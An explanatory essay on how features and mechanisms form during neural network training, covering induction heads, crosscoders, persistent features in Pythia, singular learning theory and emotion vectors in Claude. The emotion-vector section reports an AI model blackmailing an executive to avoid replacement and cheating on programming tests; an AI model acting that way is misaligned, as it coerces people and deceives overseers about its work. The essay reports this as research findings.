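### How a model learns to continue a repeated pattern

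Induction heads are the best-studied example. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. It can do this with names that did not appear in the training data.

An attention head carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*ᵢ, at the current position *i*, and another called a key, *k*ⱼ, at each position *j* up to that point. Leaving out a scaling constant, position *j* then gets the weight

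$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}$$

and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage. Later Ada", and treat each word as one token. The model then needs three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At "Lovelace", it records that the preceding word was "Ada".
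2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" represents the current word, while its keys represent the word *before* each position. The query therefore matches the key at "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises its probability as the next word.

If the matching key has a dot product of 6 with the query and the other six keys have 0, "Lovelace" gets 98.5% of the weight. Before the previous-token head forms, the keys contain nothing to match. If all seven positions then score the same, "Lovelace" gets only 14%. The induction head can't work without the previous-token head, so there is little gradient towards building it until the previous-token head exists. This dependence is also why the mechanism normally needs at least two layers.

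Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights during training. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, and then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads, and with these the model became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

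### What makes induction heads appear, and when

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly and early in training, in models of any size with at least two layers. They argued that these heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt. Later work found that different heads do most of the learning from worked examples. Also in 2022, Chan and colleagues varied the training data for networks that labelled an image after seeing a few labelled examples. The networks relied more on the examples, and less on memorised labels, when similar items came in bursts, when items within a class varied more, and when class membership kept changing. They became good at both strategies only when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as with words in natural language.

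Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied models that learn from ordinary text. To detect induction heads, they gave a model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

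Because the sequence is random, knowledge of English doesn't help, and only copying does. They then fitted a formula for the number of updates *U* before induction heads appear, where *B* is the number of sequences in each update and *C* is the length of each sequence in tokens:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of sequences reduces the updates to about 2,170 but raises the tokens to 71 million. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The formula doesn't include model size, which made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

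Whether induction heads appear at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text while varying two quantities. Frequency is how often a token returns after an earlier pair, as when "Ada" follows "Ada Lovelace". Reliability is how often the same second token then follows. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

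If 10% of positions hold a token that appeared earlier, the same next token has to follow it about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% of positions do, the same next token has to follow about 89% of the time. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. This fits a functional explanation, since copying the earlier next token is right 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

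But usefulness alone did not always produce induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was otherwise independent of the one before, no induction heads appeared by the attention score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, where copying would have been a good strategy. They suggest that such models may never learn to use earlier tokens, so induction heads may depend on an earlier stage of learning that was missing here. Other measures showed partial copying, which makes this less certain.

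Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the training pressure directly. They found the training tokens most closely tied to a small model's induction heads, many of them rare terms on their second appearance. They then trained new models in which errors on these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models for each setting. When the errors were ignored, induction heads barely formed. When they counted four times as much, the heads formed sooner and more strongly, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

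### Suppressing syntax in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a finished model harms it more than removing others. Saphra still doubted that the links matter for grammar. Across 25 separately trained models, those whose attention followed syntax more closely were no better at grammar or at predicting words.

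*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) tracked BERT through training. About 20,000 steps in, the model's attention to syntax rose abruptly and its loss fell steeply. Just afterwards, it rapidly improved at telling grammatical sentences from slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. The timing suggests that this improvement depended on the increased attention to syntax, but both could have had a common cause.

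To test this, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. With the penalty, attention to syntax never spiked, and the model stayed poor at grammar and had a higher final loss than a normally trained model. Rewarding the attention made both it and grammatical ability appear earlier, but the final model was still worse than a normally trained one.

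This is much stronger evidence for a dependence than an ablation in the finished model. But the penalty applies to *any* head that attends strongly from one related word to the other, so it makes the information harder to obtain by any direct route. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BERT's grammatical ability depends on connecting related words, but it is weaker evidence that the ability depends on heads that specialise in doing so.

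The penalised model's loss also dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model learning an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally holds back, which would mean that one useful feature can delay another.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Attention heads are easy to follow through training because they keep the same place in the network. Directions in the activations are harder to follow because they have no fixed label, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint may not suit another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) demonstrates the problem in the output weights of Pythia-160M, a small model with 154 released checkpoints. A dictionary of features fitted to the final checkpoint failed on early ones, and separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints gave no common list of features.

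A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list of features for many checkpoints at once. If *a*^θ(*x*) is the activation of checkpoint θ on input *x*, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta E^\theta a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta(x) = D^\theta f(x) + b^\theta$$

where σ keeps only a few features active. The strengths *f*(*x*) are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own matrix *D*^θ for turning them back into activations. The sparsity penalty depends on the size of each feature's column in *D*^θ as well as on its strength, so the column shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. Its length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the relative lengths of these columns to tell whether checkpoints share a feature or only one has it.

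Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied a crosscoder to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 training checkpoints. Some features were already present in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Features that an AI model rated as more complex tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features.

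Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into two phases. In the first, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens follow which, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible with that knowledge alone. In the second, it builds sparse features that reduce the loss further. This doesn't establish when the month circle forms, because their measure covers only neighbouring tokens and the circle can come from words many positions apart.

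In the larger model, most previous-token features appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order in which the heads form but not their timing. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts induction heads at about step 390 for the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could learn the general mechanism early and take much longer to learn features that apply it to particular kinds of text.

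To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues used tasks such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The teachers near the desk". They estimated the contribution of feature *i* as

$$\big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

where *x̃* is the same sentence with "teacher", and *m* is how much the model prefers "are" to "is". If a feature has strength 3 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher", and each unit raises *m* by 0.2, it contributes 0.6. (The full method averages the slope over several points between the two sentences.)

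Features for plural nouns were the first to contribute to performance. Features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later, and the features that contributed most changed over training. At each stage, removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Claiming that a feature was selected for its function requires this kind of evidence from during training, although here it comes only from simple tasks and a single layer.

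Crosscoders are also limited by the assumption that a feature responds to the same inputs at every checkpoint. A feature that slowly changes what it responds to may therefore look like two features, one fading and the other growing.

### Fifty features that last

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined whether features that form early and persist are especially important. They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at each checkpoint, then matched the features.

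To compare feature *u* at one checkpoint with feature *v* at the next, they recorded both on the same 20,000 tokens and computed the correlation

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)\big(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\big)}{\|a_u-\bar a_u\|\,\|a_v-\bar a_v\|}$$

where *a*ᵤ(*s*) is the strength of feature *u* on token *s* and *ā*ᵤ is its average. An algorithm then paired the features one to one so that the total correlation was as high as possible. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. Features that stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 counted as persistent. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. Of these, 37 (73%) and 29 (59%) already existed at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the models were still poor at predicting text.

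Next they neutralised all the persistent features together, across all four layers, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. They compared this with two other groups of about the same size. Features in the first group were similarly high in a hierarchy of activity patterns, in which a broad feature sits above the narrower features whose patterns it largely contains, but had not persisted. The second group consisted of "leaf" features, which have nothing below them in the hierarchy, chosen to be active about as often as the persistent features. The table gives the rise in loss with 95% intervals:

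| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly high in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaf | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 in loss means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. In the smaller model, however, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap considerably, so persistence may make little difference there. An interval for the difference between the two groups, measured on the same passages, would be more informative. The groups are clearly separated in the larger model, but removing leaf features raises the loss more than removing the non-persistent features above them, so a high place in the hierarchy is not a reliable sign of importance.

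In Pythia-160M, nearly all the increase in loss from removing the 51 persistent features comes from 19 that respond to things like encoding errors and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91, though the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, such as words that introduce a sentence, raised it by 0.001. Persistent features that people can easily interpret therefore seem to matter little on their own.

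Some of the early formation also follows from how persistence is defined. A feature has to exist by step 40,000 to appear in four of the six checkpoints that Stecher and colleagues chose. They argue that stricter thresholds strengthen the result, since all 37 features present at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000. But those features must have existed by then, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

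Matching separately trained autoencoders is also difficult because, as Paulo and Belrose found, two autoencoders trained on identical activations can disagree about most of their features. Some features that seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints may therefore reflect differences between the autoencoders rather than a change in the model, and some persistent features may just be the ones that autoencoders find reliably. Stecher and colleagues did repeat the analysis with other random starts and got similar numbers of persistent features. Training two autoencoders on each checkpoint would show how many features seem to appear or disappear even when the model hasn't changed.

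They also report that a feature's activity pattern settles long before its direction does. Replacing the persistent features' final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model, about as much as removing the features did. Ge and colleagues also found that directions keep rotating after step 1,000. But the rule for matching features across training steps exaggerates the contrast, because it counts a feature as new if its activity pattern changes too much but lets its direction change freely.

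The autoencoder found no persistent features in the last layer of Pythia-160M, but this may be a failure of the method and doesn't show that nothing in that layer lasted. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features it found there fell from 612 to 39, even though the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the autoencoder could no longer describe them well. Ten times as much autoencoder training barely helped.

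### Singular learning theory

*Developmental interpretability* is also the name of a research programme with its own mathematics. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed explaining a network as the result of a series of abrupt changes during training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the programme's central claim is that studying how a network develops can explain many properties that are hard to analyse at a fixed checkpoint. Simon and colleagues think the programme has the same goal as their learning mechanics but uses different tools.

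Those tools come from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient λ. Around a trained network, let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the network's own. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

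as ε approaches zero. For a single weight with loss *w*², the range of acceptable values has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss *w*⁴ the valley is flatter, the length is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A low λ therefore means that much of the network could change without making it worse.

The theory concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible weight settings by how well they explain the data. With *n* examples, this learner favours the kind of solution for which

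$$n L + \lambda \log n$$

is smallest, leaving out smaller terms. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has loss 0.45 and λ = 50. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 7,100 examples, and then switches abruptly to the complex one. Developmental interpretability relies on the conjecture that sudden changes in real training have the same kind of cause.

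Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the programme favourably but called the relation between the two a missing piece of the theory. Hoogland and his co-authors also listed ways their programme could fail. Abrupt changes might be too rare to explain much, or so common that following them simplifies nothing. Each change might involve most of the network, or the changes might be too isolated to explain the network as a whole.

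The early evidence was encouraging. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of the two-layer language model that learned induction heads, and divided training into five stages at the points where λ levelled off. Most of these stages coincided with recognisable changes, including the formation of the two kinds of head. Training from other random starts gave similar stages.

Wang and Murfet used the theory to influence which method a network learns. They trained networks to recognise correctly nested brackets, on data where counting opening and closing brackets worked equally well. According to the theory, networks should learn the method with the lower λ. They added strings chosen to raise λ for the nesting method, and all 100 new networks learned to count. They then added different strings to raise λ for counting. Average accuracy on cases where the two methods disagree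 rose from 0.31 to 0.50, as they had hoped. But λ had fallen for both methods, and by more for nesting, so they had predicted the outcome correctly but not the mechanism.

The most demanding test so far gives the theory weaker support. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets, using all 154 checkpoints. They first identified the responsible components by intervention. Accuracy fell from 61% to 15% when they removed the information about which brackets were open, but hardly changed when they removed random information of the same size. For each of 144 components, they then measured how sharply the model's predictions change when that component's weights change slightly.

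Changes in this sensitivity between checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of ablating the component (median 0.51). But replacing each component's ablation effect with the median for the whole model still gave a correlation of 0.50, so most of the match reflects a trend that all components share. A measure closer to λ was more specific to individual components. It followed changes in the ablation effect reasonably well outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09), where the components' roles are known. At the final checkpoint, a direct estimate of λ ranked components much as ablation did on artificial brackets (0.64), but not on brackets in natural text (0.16).

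Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating λ in such models moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. The theory requires estimates that describe the network's immediate surroundings, and estimates made this way may not. For now, singular learning theory seems more useful for detecting that a model is changing than for identifying which component matters for a task.

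### Does early formation show that a feature matters?

In Pythia-160M, only 37 of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 became persistent, although it is reasonable to expect early features to be important because later ones can build on them. Stecher and colleagues trained a simple model to pick out those 37 from the features' activity at that step. Only 4 of its top 37 choices were correct, which is still about nine times better than chance.

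Information can be present in a network before it has learned anything. Ji and colleagues could read how deeply brackets were nested from Pythia-1B with its random starting weights (*R*² = 0.86). But the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket was almost impossible to read at the start and became readable only through training. A probe that succeeds at step 0 is evidence about the input and the architecture, not about what training favoured.

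Forming a useful structure sooner does not always give a better model. Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches made induction heads form earlier, but the final loss improved only up to 64 sequences per batch and then got worse.

A feature may also form early and be important because its pattern occurs often. A frequent pattern affects the gradient often, so a feature for it may form quickly, and removing the feature later will worsen many predictions. The leaf features in Pythia-410M partly control for frequency because they were active about as often as the persistent ones. Removing the persistent features did roughly twice as much damage as removing the leaf features, so frequency probably isn't the whole explanation.

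The step at which a feature becomes visible can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues penalized syntactic attention for only part of training in some BERT models. Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Keeping it past about step 6,000, when the alternative strategy appeared, did lasting damage, and syntactic attention stayed weak even after the penalty was removed. In ordinary training, this attention doesn't spike until about step 20,000, so whether it would form seems to have been largely settled long before it became visible.

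## Genealogical explanation: earlier uses, inheritance and leftovers

Checkpoints can show when a feature formed, but the network may have used it differently then. In his 1887 book on the genealogy of morality, Friedrich Nietzsche accused historians of law of overlooking this kind of change. They found a purpose in punishment, such as revenge or deterrence, and assumed that people had invented punishment for that purpose. Nietzsche thought the procedure was older than its use as punishment, and that people had since used it for many purposes, from compensating victims to celebrating a victory over an enemy. He argued that even a perfect understanding of what an organ or a custom is good for doesn't reveal how it began.

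A genealogical explanation of a feature has to allow that training may have kept the feature for different reasons at different stages, and that at some stages there may have been no reason.

### Real histories and idealised ones

Some philosophers tell genealogies they know are simplified. Edward Craig imagined a small community whose members need true information from one another, and so need a way to pick out good informants. He proposed that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need. Bernard Williams gave a similar account of truthfulness, but added needs that arose at particular times in history. According to *Purity and Practical Reason* (Smyth, 2023), the approach arguably began with David Hume's account of property rights.

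Queloz (2021), in *When Genealogy Is Called For*, a chapter of his book *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, calls this pragmatic genealogy and divides it into two steps. The philosopher first builds a model in which some basic need makes a primitive version of a practice worth having. The philosopher then adds further needs, including those of a particular time and place, and checks whether the primitive version turns into the practice people actually have. The closer the match, the better the support for the original guess. Queloz (2024), in *Précis*, adds that changing the model's assumptions shows when the practice would be pointless.

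Queloz writes about human concepts, but the toy model of superposition can partly explain a network's concepts in the same way. The basic need in this model is to rebuild the input from too few dimensions, and varying how often the features are active shows when overlap between them stops being worthwhile. Adding correlated words and weight decay then makes the model more like real networks, much as Queloz's second step makes his starting model more realistic.

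However, that toy model mostly compares the best arrangements under different conditions and has no sequence of needs. Queloz classifies a static model like this as a prototype-based explanation and reserves "genealogy" for models that change over time. By this standard, a toy model is an idealised genealogy only if it shows how one use helps make another possible.

An idealised genealogy by itself shows only how something could have arisen, and records are needed to show how it did. In *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, Queloz rejects a sharp contrast between idealisation and historical explanation. He adds that some concepts are so basic that every known society already had them, so there is no record of their origin. Networks can in principle be better documented, because developers can save as many checkpoints as they like. But as Saphra told Quanta Magazine, companies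 rarely share them, and researchers hardly ever get to compare several training runs of a large model.

### What counts as an ancestor

A feature's closest ancestors are its counterparts at earlier checkpoints, and finding them requires a rule for what makes two features the same. Stecher and colleagues used a rule that can track a feature that keeps responding to the same inputs, but it doesn't show whether later layers have begun to use the feature differently.

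About a third of the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues found in the two Pythia models were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. These lineages began by chance in the random starting weights rather than because the features were useful. Stecher and colleagues also report that persistent features had "recruited" 64% of all active features in the smaller model by the end of training, meaning that chains of overlapping activity connect each recruited feature to a persistent one. But overlap isn't evidence of descent, since a feature for cats would overlap with a feature for animals even if the two had formed separately.

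Chatbots also have an ancestor, the pre-trained base model. Developers make a chatbot by fine-tuning the base model's weights, so the chatbot can literally inherit a feature from it.

Distillation instead trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student doesn't need to share any weights with the teacher, and may learn to produce similar text using different features. Some models have both kinds of ancestor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and then learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

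### A direction that was there before its present use

When this distilled model works through a problem, it often stops, writes "Wait" and tries another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether this backtracking relies on something already present in Llama. They took 300 pieces of the distilled model's reasoning and ran both models on them. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted the average over all the text.

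The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. When Ward and colleagues added Llama's direction to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as when they added its own direction. Neither direction made Llama backtrack. Llama's direction also didn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so its effect must depend on what later layers do with it. This suggests that fine-tuning connected a direction Llama already had to backtracking.

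The evidence comes from one model, and random noise also made that model write "wait" somewhat more often. The direction is active through much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, so it can only be part of the mechanism. The experiment also doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, has a similar direction. Ward and colleagues have good evidence that the distilled model inherited the direction from Llama, but "repurposed" implies an earlier purpose, and nobody has identified what Llama uses it for. A first step would be to remove the direction from Llama and record which predictions get worse.

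A model can inherit old directions even if fine-tuning changes much else about it. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a model's reasoning as a series of switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change. Models fine-tuned for reasoning, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, had more clearly differentiated patterns of switching than their base models. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises the process as a whole, but a model reorganised in this way could still keep many of its old features.

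Counting how many of a chatbot's features are inherited from its base model and how many are new is difficult. Researchers can train a crosscoder on both models together, then look for features that only the chatbot has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2b. A crosscoder with the usual sparsity penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chatbot, but most of them were artefacts of the penalty. The base model often encoded the same information, which the crosscoder had assigned to other dictionary items. A crosscoder that directly limited the number of active features identified chatbot-only features much more reliably.

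The opposite error, missing some features that really are new, is also possible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders are biased towards learning features that both models share.

### Emotion concepts, from human writers to an AI assistant

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied a case where the earlier use is easier to guess. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks people's emotions should be better at predicting what they write. Post-training then teaches the model to write as an AI assistant. The researchers argue that the assistant is in some ways another character, and that the model draws on what it has learned about human characters to write the assistant's part.

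Researchers examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when a user mentioned feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg.

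These vectors don't seem to be specific to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted emotion vectors from dialogues between a human and an assistant, then relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got very similar vectors. They also measured the activity of the original vectors in the base model and the post-trained model, just before the assistant's reply. Activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were similar on both kinds of prompt (a correlation of 0.90).

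This comparison assumes that a direction means the same thing in both models. The high correlations make that plausible, but a stronger test would extract emotion vectors from each model separately and compare them, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking.

The vectors affect what the assistant does. In one test, the assistant learns that a new system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while subtracting it or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly boosted. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions" and stress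 that they don't imply the model feels anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the emotion mechanisms might not be mere holdovers from pre-training, because they could help guide the assistant. The steering experiments show that the vectors have a role function in the assistant's behaviour, but not that post-training kept them for that role. Anthropic was not trying to reward blackmail, and the vectors' earlier use explains it better than selection in post-training does. If a feature helped the model predict what desperate people do, activating it while the model writes as the assistant should make desperate acts more likely.

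The account of the earlier use is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Researchers could test it by removing the emotion vectors from the base model and checking whether its predictions of arguments and love letters get worse by more than its predictions of instruction manuals.

### A leftover in an image classifier

A leftover is a structure that was useful earlier in training but is no longer used, so showing that something is a leftover requires evidence from at least two points in training. The best-documented candidates are the class-selective neurons that Saphra described, which image classifiers don't seem to need. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that whether a classifier needs these neurons depends on when one removes them.

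They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is its average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A neuron with an average of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity shot up throughout the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it fell again over the next few epochs, though not to zero, while in the last layers it stayed high.

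Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons, starting with the most selective, at different epochs of training. In the early and middle layers, this generally reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later, although one group of layers showed the trend less clearly. The damage from ablating random neurons hardly changed over time, so the network hadn't simply become more robust overall.

They also added a strong penalty on selectivity in these layers. With the penalty from the start, the network did significantly worse throughout training. When they introduced it after the fifth epoch, or even after the first, the network did almost as well as one without it. Selectivity in these layers seems to matter in the first epoch and hardly at all afterwards.

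This is good evidence that the network can do without the selective neurons later, but weaker evidence that it no longer uses them. A network trained under a penalty for 85 epochs has plenty of time to learn a substitute. The ablations are more direct, but they show only that the selective neurons matter less than they did earlier, and less than random neurons, so they may still contribute. Even in the first epochs, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones.

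It is also unclear what the selective neurons do early in training. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers have similar activations at that stage, and suggest that late layers use the selective neurons as a crude shortcut. They leave open how this helps the network train. When they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs, so early selectivity speeds up learning but may not be necessary.

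### An ability that fades while its parts survive

Whole abilities can disappear during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that networks trained to label images first learned to use the examples in the prompt, then gradually stopped and relied on labels stored in their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout. Earlier researchers had missed the decline because they stopped training before in-context learning reached its peak.

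Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, investigated what happens inside the network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore succeed in two ways:

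- It could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label.
- It could remember which label goes with the character, then look for that label in the prompt and copy it.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy the network was using. A network that matches characters then gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Early in training, the network matched characters. It used both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and after that it relied on memory.

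The induction heads in the second layer gained a new use after the first strategy disappeared, rather than becoming leftovers. Singh and colleagues tested this by combining parts of the network from different checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, the network behaved almost the same as before, except at the very start. When they held the first layer fixed at one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on. So the second layer kept doing much the same thing, copying a label from the prompt, while changes in the first layer determined which label it copied.

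The later strategy had also helped the earlier one to form. On data that only character matching could solve, the network learned very slowly from scratch, but quickly if Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. That layer might have carried traces of earlier character matching, so the researchers repeated the test with layers from networks that had only ever been able to use memory. The second layer still helped, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that, it was probably too specialised.

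They summarise this history in a toy model that learns four lists of numbers, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, by minimising

$$\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Stars mark the correct values. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every combination of entries, so a strategy works well only when all three parts are right. Character matching needs **a**, **b** and **c**, while memory needs **d**, **b** and **c**. The shared parts **b** and **c** stand for the second layer, and the last term makes **a** and **d** compete for the first. Character matching appears first because **a** has 20 entries and **d** has 160, which makes **a** quicker to learn. The model later erases **a** because perfect matching still leaves some loss when μ is above zero, whereas perfect memory brings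 the loss to zero once **a** has vanished.

This toy model comes much closer to an idealised genealogy than the one for superposition, because the order of events is part of the explanation. It also led to a successful prediction that the faster strategy should last if μ is zero. Singh and colleagues tried to create this condition by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either.

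Shared heads can't explain every case, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same kind of fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads. It attributes fading to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity, in which a general method gives way to memorising. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews other explanations. In one, using the prompt is more accurate at first for rare classes, but memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of each. These accounts explain why the network changes strategy, while Singh and colleagues also explain what happens to the network's parts, so more than one could be right.

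### Tracing a feature to training examples

The history of a feature also includes the texts that produced it. Retraining a model without each text in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Let *f* measure how strongly a feature or mechanism is present, and let *L*_z be the loss on training example *z*. If *z* counted slightly more in training, *f* would change at a rate of approximately

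$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_z$$

where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights.

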